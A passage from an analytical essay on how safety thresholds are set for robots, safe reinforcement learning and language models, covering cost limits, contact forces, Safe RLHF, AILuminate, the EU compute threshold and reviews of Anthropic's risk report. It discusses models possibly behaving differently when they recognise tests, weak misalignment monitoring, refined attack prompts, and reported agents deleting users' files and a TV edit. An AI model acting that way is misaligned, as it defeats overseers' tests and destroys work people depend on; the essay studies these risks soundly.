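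The agent also gave up reward for safety, averaging 2.4, whereas PPO earned about 26 on the same task in Ji and colleagues' tests. CPO had more clean runs, 86 per cent, but its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, which would bring back something like the conventional scanner.

Another test gave the other methods a threshold of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe and earned little more reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly. This seems to conflict with CRAX, where a stricter threshold clearly reduced reward, but CRAX used different tasks and a different range of thresholds. How much reward a stricter limit sacrifices depends on the task, so a designer has to measure it for each one.

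A zero threshold is right if every cost stands for a catastrophe, which isn't true of the benchmark's costs. In one task, the one-legged hopper's speed limit is half the speed of an earlier agent, and a single step above that limit makes the whole run fail. A brief touch counts the same as a long crush. Industrial standards use zero selectively, since they rule out contact with a moving robot under speed and separation monitoring but not under power and force limiting. Someone has to decide which harms to rule out and which to limit before zero makes sense as a threshold.

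### Changing the cost function

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) examines why agents still violate constraints when the threshold is zero. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the threshold, but with a threshold of 0, both still committed some violations after training had settled.

The first attempt used negative thresholds, which no agent can meet. At a threshold of −1, CPO stopped committing safety violations but lost much of its reward, because it used every update to cut cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at zero.

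They then changed the cost. A cost of 1 on contact gives the agent no warning beforehand, so they added up every movement towards the nearest obstacle instead:

```
cost at step t = max(distance at step t−1 − distance at step t, 0)
```

A robot that moves from 50 cm to 45 cm away from a pillar has a cost of 5 cm, even though it is in no danger yet. CPO quickly learned to avoid all violations under this cost function but performed its task poorly. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a good reward.

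None of the costs that He and colleagues designed by hand worked well for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so they had a program search for one. It started with 50 random cost functions, each a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers. It added each function to the original cost and trained one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with the result, which took 100 training runs per generation. It then kept the 10% of functions that led to the fewest violations, made altered copies of them and repeated the process. Agents trained with the resulting function had no violations in any of the environments tested, including ones with other robots and obstacles, and earned about as much reward as before.

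This method seems to work well for making agents comply with a rule, but it doesn't improve the rule. The search scores each function by the original cost of 1 per unsafe step, so any mistake about what counts as unsafe carries over. The evolved cost also has no meaning outside training. A cost of 0.3 for a position means only that such a number helped other agents avoid unsafe steps.

Learning costs from human judgements, as Ray and colleagues suggested, could improve the rule that assigns them. They expected a separate list of "don'ts" to be easier to learn than one combined reward, and proposed testing this in Safety Gym. A person who watches two clips of a robot can see that a hard blow is worse than a light touch, but a cost of 1 per step can't express that difference. Developers have since applied learned costs to text written by language models.

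Comparisons alone can't supply a threshold. Suppose people agree that blow A is worse than blow B, and B is worse than touch C. Costs of 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do costs of 1,000, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 25 per run on average, the first scale allows eight of the worst blows in every run, and the second allows one in 40 runs. To choose between the scales, someone needs to know how badly each blow hurts.

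## Robots trained against measured contact limits

Designers of some learning systems set the safety limit as a force in newtons or an energy in joules instead of a count of unsafe steps. They can build the limit into training, so that the agent loses reward for pressing too hard. They can also put a separate layer between the agent and the motors to change any command that would break the limit. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used both methods with a small robot arm, the UR3e, trained to pick objects such as screws out of a person's open palm, where the gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand.

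### The 50 N threshold

ContactRL sets its limit at 50 N, which it describes as the force above which contact causes discomfort. For this number, it cites Bilyea, French and Abdullah, who modelled contact forces in everyday activities, and Herbster, who modelled collisions with a trapped body part. The number does not come from the robot standard, and the paper doesn't specify a part of the hand or a contact area.

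A limit of 50 N is well below what ISO/TS 15066 allows on the hand, which is 140 N in a pinch and 280 N in an impact, but it can still permit pain, depending on what touches the skin. In the Mainz pain study, half the volunteers felt pain at 44 N or less when a plunger of about 2 cm² pressed on the back of the hand. A screw or the corner of a gripper may press on a smaller area and cause pain at a lower force.

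The robot learned in a simulator that modelled the hand as a flat plate of 0.5 kg. Mulkana and colleagues give the plate's mass and friction but not its stiffness, which also affects the force of an impact.

### The threshold inside the reward

The reward has four terms, each with a weight:

- **Reach.** The agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the hand and gains 500 when it reaches the object.
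- **Safety.** On contact, the reward depends on the force F.
- **Jerk.** This term is meant to discourage abrupt changes from one step to the next.
- **Proximity.** This term encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it.

The paper gives one safety formula for forces up to 50 N and another for higher forces, but both simplify to 50 − F. Nothing special happens at the threshold. With the weights that Mulkana and colleagues chose, 1 for reach and 2 for safety, a single step of contact earns:

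| Force on the hand | Contact bonus | Safety term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 500 | +80 | 580 |
| 49 N | 500 | +2 | 502 |
| 51 N | 500 | −2 | 498 |
| 250 N | 500 | −400 | 100 |

The agent still gets more reward for a contact at five times the threshold than for no contact. Raising the threshold to 100 N would add 100 to every total, so the agent would gain just as much as before by making gentler contact. In this reward, the 50 N threshold mainly determines which runs later count as violations.

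The safety term still works as an incentive, because the agent loses 2 points for every extra newton. When the agent was rewarded only for reaching, 52 per cent of simulated runs exceeded 50 N. Adding the safety term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13 per cent. Mulkana and colleagues tried five combinations of weights and kept the one that best balanced speed and safety. It used all four terms and had a violation rate of 0.2 per cent. They found that without the proximity term the arm could still approach too abruptly, so the violation rate also depends on terms that don't include force.

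A much steeper penalty above 50 N would make the threshold matter more during training. But because the agent maximises average reward, enough successful handovers could still outweigh the penalty for a rare hard blow.

### Results in simulation and with people

In 1,000 simulated runs, the final policy succeeded about 87 per cent of the time and exceeded 50 N once (0.1 per cent, not the 0.2 per cent in the paper). At one handover a minute, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one violation every two eight-hour shifts.

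Mulkana and colleagues also trained policies with two methods that treat safety as a constraint separate from the reward. CPO succeeded in 33 per cent of runs and had seven violations in total, while SAC-Lagrangian succeeded in 56 per cent and had one. The force penalty therefore did at least as well as the formal constraints, but single violations are too few to rank the methods by safety. The paper doesn't give the cost thresholds for the two constrained methods, and those thresholds could affect their success rates.

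For the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues added a layer that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. If a command would exceed this, the layer reduces the speed and keeps the direction. Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five kinds of object. Every measured force was below 10 N, and 95 per cent of the handovers stayed below 7 N. (The paper's statistical test has the degrees of freedom of a study with eight people, not twelve.)

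These handovers were gentle partly because the participants had instructions to be cautious and some adjusted their hands to help the robot. In a separate set of reaching trials, the robot came within 1 cm of its target only half the time. The robot's wrist sensor took a reading every 4 milliseconds, about as long as a hand impact takes to reach its peak, so it could have missed part of a sharp blow.

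The trials also never came near the 50 N limit, so they don't show that the added layer would enforce it. Mulkana and colleagues say that the energy limit guarantees a force below 50 N, but they chose 0.30 joules by experiment, and the standard's model contradicts the guarantee. With their assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg, 0.30 joules corresponds to 0.80 m/s, and at that speed the model gives about 133 N on a free hand and 212 N on a trapped one. Keeping the force on a trapped hand below 50 N would require a limit of about 0.017 joules, or 0.19 m/s. A limit on kinetic energy also doesn't stop a slow arm from pressing harder and harder on a trapped hand.

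### A layer that can overrule the agent

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a layer that applies separation monitoring to a learning agent. The agent picks a new goal for a simulated arm five times a second, and the layer checks the motion 250 times a second. The layer calculates everywhere the person could be before the robot can stop, using the ISO 13855 assumption that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. If the arm could hit the person while moving, the robot follows a braking plan that the layer has already checked.

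Without the layer, the agent hit the simulated person in about 20 per cent of runs with random goals. Adding a large penalty for collisions did not improve its training. With the layer, the robot never hit the person while moving, although in about 10 per cent of runs the person walked into it while it stood still. Both agents reached the goal about 65 per cent of the time, so the layer did not visibly reduce success in this task. In a second task, where the person blocked the direct path, only the agent with the layer learned to go round. The other agent still collided in about a quarter of its runs late in training, and each collision ended the run before it could learn more.

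That layer rules out contact with a moving robot, so it would also prevent a handover. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a later version, SARA shield, which allows contact below an energy limit. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the person could be trapped.

| Body part | Blunt contact | Sharp edge, person free to move | Sharp edge, person trapped |
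|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

*Energy limits in SARA shield, in joules.*

The limits for blunt contact come from the robot standard, and most of the limits for edges come from tests on animal tissue. In simulations with recorded movements of six people, the robot with a blunt tool covered 92.6 per cent of the path it would have covered with no protection. The figure was 59.2 per cent for a robot that had to stop before any contact and 38.5 per cent for one with a constant speed cap of 250 mm/s. In physical tests, the arm struck a certified force-measuring device five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no impact exceeded its limit.

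The guarantee holds only if the system has the person's position and the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. At the hand stiffness given in the standard, 0.49 joules corresponds to about 271 N, nearly twice the pinch limit, so protecting a trapped hand also requires the robot to let go quickly. In the tests, a second mechanism with a force sensor reacted within 100 milliseconds.

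### The same limit in training and in use

In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two uses of a limit. Their robot had to find its way through a maze by touch. An energy tank limited how much energy the controller could add by stiffening the arm's response, and a second limit capped how fast the controller could add that energy. Some agents trained with these limits as constraints, and a single violation ended the run.

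Training alone did not reliably keep agents within the energy limits. An agent trained with a budget of 4 joules succeeded in 91 per cent of its test runs but still sometimes emptied the tank. An agent trained without energy limits succeeded every time when tested without them, but consistently broke the limit on energy flow when tested under the same limits as the other agents. With an enforcement layer added, no agent broke either energy limit, and those trained with a budget generally used less energy. Zhang and colleagues left the layer out during training because an agent cannot learn from mistakes that the layer corrects. Thumm and Althoff's agent did learn with its layer on, but its problem was different because its collisions kept ending the runs.

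Even with the layer, one agent exceeded the force limit twice in simulation. The layer enforced the energy limits exactly but did not check force, so a designer has to choose which quantity to limit as carefully as the value of the limit.

### Large models and a factory robot

Many newer robots learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies energy and separation limits based on ISO/TS 15066 to diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. The safety layer only slows or stops the arm on its intended path, because a detour can take it into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

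In three simulated tasks with a moving ball as the obstacle, the unprotected policy succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent with the layer and its contact limits and 4 per cent with a filter that steers around obstacles. Success was still only 70 per cent with the new system's safety check switched off, so most of the loss seems to come from how the system turns the policy's output into motion.

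Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, point out that a robot can't complete its task by braking when an obstacle stays in the way. They let the safety filter steer the robot around the obstacle and trained the model on demonstrations that follow several different paths. On a real arm, this raised the rate of safe successes from 0 to as much as 90 per cent. *VLPSA* (2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it holds, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers moving hazards. All three filters keep the robot away from objects, so they resemble separation monitoring more than force limiting.

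*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned system that used contact limits in a working factory. Its two arms worked without a fence for just over five hours, soldering cables into 108 electric motors. The robot slowed when people came near and stopped if they came closer. In a replay of recorded data, this added 9 per cent to production time, compared with 23 per cent for a system that stopped whenever anything came within a fixed distance.

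Kim and colleagues calculated a peak energy of 0.295 joules in the slow zone, which is below SARA's blunt-contact limits for the hand, arms and chest but 2.68 times the limit for the face. They left the face out because the tools stay below 1.2 m, under average head height, but a worker who bends down to load parts could still have their face that low. Reducing the slow-zone speed from 70 to about 43 per cent of normal would reduce the energy to roughly the face limit. The calculation also assumes blunt contact, although one arm carries a soldering iron, and no energy limit in SARA covers burns. Kim and colleagues did not seek full safety certification.

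### How common measured limits are

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, surveyed learning methods for tasks such as grinding, insertion and massage. They treat limits on force and energy as a main foundation of safety, so physical quantities are well established in this field. They also conclude that vision-language-action models can help choose a sensible plan, while a lower layer still has to keep the contact itself within limits. But none of the six criteria by which the survey compares families of methods asks where a limit came from. The work described here gives varied answers:

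| Study | Limit | Source of the number | Physical contact in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulkana and colleagues | 50 N | Two papers on modelling contact | Hands of twelve people |
| Zhang and colleagues (maze) | 40 N and 6 J | Another robotics paper; trial runs | Maze walls |
| SARA shield | 0.02 to 2.0 J | Robot standard; animal tissue | Measuring device and pendulum |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.49 J for the hand | SARA shield | Motors and cables |

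A limit taken from the standard also inherits the standard's errors. At the breastbone, the force and stiffness that Behrens and Zimmermann used correspond to about 0.23 joules, a seventh of SARA's 1.6-joule limit for the chest. The factory robot's 0.295 joules would exceed that lower figure. Proving that a robot never exceeds 1.6 joules does not show that 1.6 joules is painless. For the back of the hand, Behrens and Zimmermann's figures give about 0.65 joules, so the present limit is stricter than necessary.

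Better data would help, but the survey reports that records of failed and nearly failed contacts are scarce, and that no common benchmark compares approaches to safety on the same contact task. Tests with people could also record more than force. Mulkana and colleagues did not report how the handovers felt to participants, but they plan to ask in future work because comfort depends on the duration and area of contact as well as force.

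## How harm is scored and limited for language models

No instrument can measure how harmful a paragraph is the way a force sensor measures how hard a robot presses on a hand, so developers of language models usually start from people's opinions of the text. They train a second model to predict those opinions, then use its score as a cost in training or count how many answers it rejects. Laws and company policies mostly limit other things, such as the amount of computation used in training or a level of risk described in words.

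### Two sets of labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But a single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

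*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. The Peking University team believed it was the first to combine RLHF with the cost constraints of safe reinforcement learning. The chatbot they trained is very small by today's standards, but the method is still a clear example of turning opinions into a cost.

Seventy crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from terrorism to animal abuse. The crowdworkers also ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the other labels trained a cost model C:

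```
P(answer A is more harmful than answer B) = σ(C(A) − C(B))
P(answer A is unsafe)                     = σ(C(A))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The first line alone does not set the zero point, because adding 10 to every cost changes none of the differences. The second line sets it. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, give it a cost of 0, and treat each safety label as a comparison with it. An answer with a cost of 0 then has a 50 per cent chance of being labelled unsafe, compared with about 95 per cent at a cost of 3 and about 5 per cent at −3.

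This gives the cost a meaning, which rankings of a simulated robot's collisions alone could not do. But the cost measures how likely a rater is to object to an answer, not how much damage the answer would do. An insult that every rater rejects can receive a higher cost than wrong advice about a drug dose if half of them miss the error.

The raters also never compared an insult with instructions for a bomb, because both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt. Only the safe/unsafe label links the costs of different topics, and it doesn't record severity, even though the 14 categories include both child abuse and "controversial topics, politics".

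### How often the raters agreed

The crowdworkers agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. When they gave one overall preference instead, they agreed 61.65 per cent of the time. Asking separate questions therefore increased agreement, although two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time.

Another check gave a much better result. The researchers inspected at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the labels they checked. If each crowdworker independently answered 90 per cent of two-way questions correctly, any two would agree 82 per cent of the time, not 67. Inspectors probably approve a label they find defensible even when they might have chosen the other one.

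A cost model trained on such labels has similar limits. On test data, it ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the raters about 75 per cent of the time. It predicted the safe/unsafe label correctly for 96 per cent of answers in the first round of training. In the next two rounds, after researchers had added prompts meant to provoke bad answers, accuracy fell to about 85 per cent.

The Mainz pain study published how pain thresholds varied between people, but a single learned cost doesn't show how much raters differ. A developer who wants to protect the most sensitive tenth of users can't tell from the score what limit those users need.

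### A threshold for the average answer

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. Since training can't guarantee that for all possible answers, they limited the average instead:

```
maximise     E[ R(answer) ]
subject to   E[ C(answer) ] ≤ threshold
```

Dai and colleagues set the threshold to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. They describe it as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, but they don't derive either value. Both appear in a table of training settings, along with the learning rates.

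A threshold of −3 on the average cost works as a 5 per cent limit on unsafe answers only if every answer has a cost close to −3. Suppose nine answers have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 15. The average is −3, so the chatbot meets the threshold, although one answer in ten is almost certainly unsafe. Averages can also hide a simulated robot's worst runs, but the problem is worse for chatbots because their costs can be negative, so a very safe answer offsets more of an unsafe answer's cost than a merely safe one does.

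*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) addresses this by penalising violations prompt by prompt, so that safe answers can't make up for unsafe ones. It still defines a safe answer as one with a cost of 0 or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects instead that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. Its method trains against a stricter limit, then tests the model and accepts it only if a statistical upper bound on the average cost is low enough. This checks compliance better, but the guarantee applies to the learned cost, so harm that the raters missed can go uncounted.

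Safe RLHF reduced the share of its chatbot's answers that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent over three rounds of training, as tested on the team's own prompts. These percentages are easier to interpret than a cost of −3, because they measure how often people judged an answer harmful.

### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, grades chatbots on a percentage of this kind. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice on subjects such as health. The chatbot answers one prompt at a time, and a group of other models classifies each answer by whether it violates the benchmark's rules.

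| Grade | Share of answers that violate the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

MLCommons confirms on its website that four of the five grades are relative to a reference score. The benchmark's developers take the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and use the worse score as the reference. This ensures that at least two widely available models earn Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard for everyone.

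Suppose the reference system violates the rules in 4 per cent of its answers. A chatbot with the same rate is graded Good, although one answer in 25 breaks the rules. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1 per cent, the same chatbot is graded Poor. Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits for simulated bodies can change in the same way, because they depend on how fast an earlier agent ran.

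A relative grade helps someone choose between two chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues also want it to help non-specialists decide whether to release a system, but it is less useful for that because even the best available small model may not be safe enough.

The 0.1 per cent limit for the top grade is absolute, but it isn't based on measured harm either. Ghosh and colleagues call it the current ideal. They chose a rate that no system had reached at the time to encourage progress.

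A rate this low is also hard to verify. A chatbot would have to answer about 3,000 prompts without a violation before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate was 0.1 per cent or less. Mistakes by the judging models matter even more. The developers tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable answers. If they flagged one acceptable answer in a thousand, a chatbot that committed no violations would still reach the limit. This affects the relative grades less, because the same judges also overcount the reference system's violations.

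AILuminate counts every violation equally, from a mild slur to usable advice on making a weapon. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded scale as a possible improvement. Its violation rate also applies only to ordinary users and fixed prompts. In a preliminary study for the benchmark, the testing company PRISM Eval automatically refined its attack prompts and raised their success rate from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps.

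### A compute threshold in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold for training computation, which can be calculated without judging any text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

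The Act's preamble justifies counting operations on the grounds that computation was one of the relevant ways to approximate a model's capabilities when the law came into force. It doesn't explain why the line is at 10^25 operations, which it describes as an initial threshold for the Commission to adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on large models above a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Neither government derived its threshold from an injury or a loss.

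A developer can estimate computation before training begins, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's answers. But better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations. The Act allows for errors in both directions, since a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

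The closest equivalent in the robot standards to a threshold measured in computing operations is the boundary between Class I and Class II robots. Both determine how strict the other requirements are, and neither limits what the robot or model does in use. The robot boundary includes a force that engineers can compare with pain thresholds, but nobody has a formula that converts computing operations into harm.

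### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to close part of that gap by asking experts. In their scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large company with targeted emails, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. They divided the attack into six steps and asked the experts how likely the group was to succeed at one of them, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25 per cent for a group without a language model.

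The experts looked at five exercises from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest its language model could solve. They answered alone, discussed their answers in one of two discussion groups, and answered again, all within 15 minutes per exercise.

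Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven completed the workshop. Murray and colleagues then excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| 42 minutes | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 |
| 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
| 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

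*Final estimates of the chance of success, in per cent, from the five experts with published answers for every exercise.*

The five experts' answers for the hardest exercise average 58 per cent, but none of them gave a figure close to that. The average also doesn't settle which of their two views is right. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. Group B thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of building malware that functions in a real network.

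The close agreement within each group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the group's members had just talked to one another. On the 244-minute exercise, one member of group A raised their estimate from 40 to 55 per cent after the discussion. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

The spread matters for any decision that uses the estimate, because expected damage rises in proportion to the chance of success at this step if the other five stay the same. A 38 per cent chance gives about one and a half times the baseline damage, and a 75 per cent chance gives three times. Models have improved a lot at such exercises since early 2025, so the relevant rows of the table are now the bottom ones, where the experts disagreed most.

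*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the approach to whole risk models, which often contain tens of quantities to estimate. Experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity at five levels of capability. They do this in two rounds, over a longer period than the pilot's rushed schedule allowed. One expert estimating everything in a model with 30 such quantities would still have to give 300 answers, each requiring the same inference from a benchmark task to a crime.

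### Claims of low risk without a measured limit

AI companies also set their own thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's policy included a numeric threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It applied if one year's growth in effective training compute, a measure that includes better algorithms, equaled two average years of growth from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated the average from past progress at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. But Anthropic chose to set the threshold at two years of growth in one, and the calculation doesn't show that harm begins there.

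Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even well-informed reviewers could not determine whether the models had crossed it, whereas an inspector with a force gauge can usually tell whether a robot exceeds 140 N.

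Outsiders are in a worse position. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The report's argument about misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, has no numeric limit. It is a chain of eight claims, with likelihoods stated in words. One claim is that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to exist without Anthropic having noticed it. Four supporting claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models.

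How much the four pieces of evidence together lower the probability depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 per cent. Starting from even odds, four independent pieces of evidence, two of each strength, would lower the probability to about 2 per cent, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four relied on the same assumption, the probability could stay near 20 per cent. One assumption they might share is that models behave the same when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Redundant safety channels in a robot have the same weakness when one fault can disable both.

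Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. There was no measured limit to check, so they had to judge which parts of the case supported its conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

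They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a test that gives the same result whether the risk is high or low provides no evidence. If the conclusion relies mainly on the model's limited capabilities, it becomes out of date as soon as the company builds a stronger model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

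Verbal ratings make it hard to follow a risk over time. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between the company's first and second reports. Readers can't tell from those words whether the risk grew by half or tenfold. Outside reviewers can still challenge a rating. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's claim of "very low" risk from automated research. The August report rates that risk as "low".

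### The case for using judgement

Murray and colleagues argue that expert judgement is unavoidable at first, because some AI risks have no precedent and existing records contain little information about the others. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, where waiting for enough accidents would be unacceptable. The people who wrote the robot standards were in the same position with the eye and the larynx.

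A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it writes down an estimate. A written estimate at least lets others correct it. Researchers could check the provisional force limits for robots because ISO had published the limits and their origin. Murray and colleagues' workshop similarly identified a question that further research could answer, namely whether skill at hacking exercises carries over to real malware. They suggest experiments comparing how well people perform a task with and without a language model.

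The main danger is that people will treat a guess as a measurement. A curve fitted to five experts' estimates looks much like one fitted to the pain thresholds of a hundred volunteers. A company also has a conflict of interest when it sets its own threshold, judges whether it has crossed it, and controls what reviewers may publish. Lack of data is a poor excuse when researchers can study a harm directly, as they can with some of a chatbot's effects on its users.

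How much a wrong guess matters depends on what the number is for. If the EU's compute threshold is too low, some developers carry out unnecessary evaluations. If a company releases a model because it underestimated the chance of a catastrophe, other people bear the consequences. Judgement is therefore easier to defend in a number that triggers closer scrutiny than in one that ends it. A number used to end scrutiny should come with the individual estimates and the reasons behind them, as Murray and colleagues' does, so that a sceptic can change the 25 per cent baseline or leave out one of the groups and recalculate the result.

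## Deriving a limit for an AI agent from measured harm

Researchers can measure the harm from lost files directly, so a limit on it doesn't have to start from experts' guesses. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to tidy its employees' computers, so the agent may delete files. A safety team has to decide how much damage is tolerable and turn that into a rule that software can apply. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

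### Counting hours instead of files

The number of deleted files is a poor measure of harm, although it is easy to log. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 because it mishandled junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another place on the disk. Deleting 48,000 temporary files would do less harm than deleting one unfinished thesis that took years of work.

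The team therefore defines harm as hours of unrecoverable work, meaning the time people would need to recreate whatever they can't restore. This measure can differ a lot from how serious an incident first looks. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a November 2026 case in which an agent deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The professor, William Baude, got the files back through Dropbox, so the unrecoverable loss was close to zero. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case from a month earlier, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season. If ten editors had worked on the season for three months, the loss would be nearly 5,000 hours.

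The definition leaves out distress, missed deadlines and the time people spend restoring files. It also fails for a photograph of a dead relative, which nobody can recreate, however many hours they spend. The company needs a separate rule for irreplaceable files, such as never deleting photographs, much as the robot standard has a separate rule for the eyes and the larynx.

### How bad a wrong deletion is

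A wrong deletion removes something its owner wanted to keep. The team can measure how severe these deletions are with a dry run, in which the agent lists what it would delete without deleting anything, and the owners mark the mistakes. This is better than asking volunteers how long they would need to recreate a random sample of their files, because the agent doesn't choose files at random. The team then tries to restore each marked file from a backup and asks the owner to estimate how many hours it would take to recreate whatever can't be restored. Since people may estimate badly, the team also times a smaller group recreating some short documents.

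Suppose the dry run covers 20,000 tasks and turns up 1,000 wrong deletions, each in a different task.

| Unrecoverable work | Share of wrong deletions | Average loss | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 hours | 0 |
| Under 1 hour | 6% | 0.5 hours | 0.03 |
| 1 to 8 hours | 3% | 4 hours | 0.12 |
| 8 to 40 hours | 0.9% | 20 hours | 0.18 |
| Over 40 hours | 0.1% | 200 hours | 0.20 |

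*Illustrative severity data.*

The average loss is 0.53 hours, and more than a third of it comes from the single worst case in the thousand. A second sample of the same size would contain no such case 37 per cent of the time, and its average would then be about 0.33 hours. The average depends too much on one case to be a good basis for a limit, so the team decides to limit how often serious losses happen instead.

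### A tolerable severity and a tolerable rate

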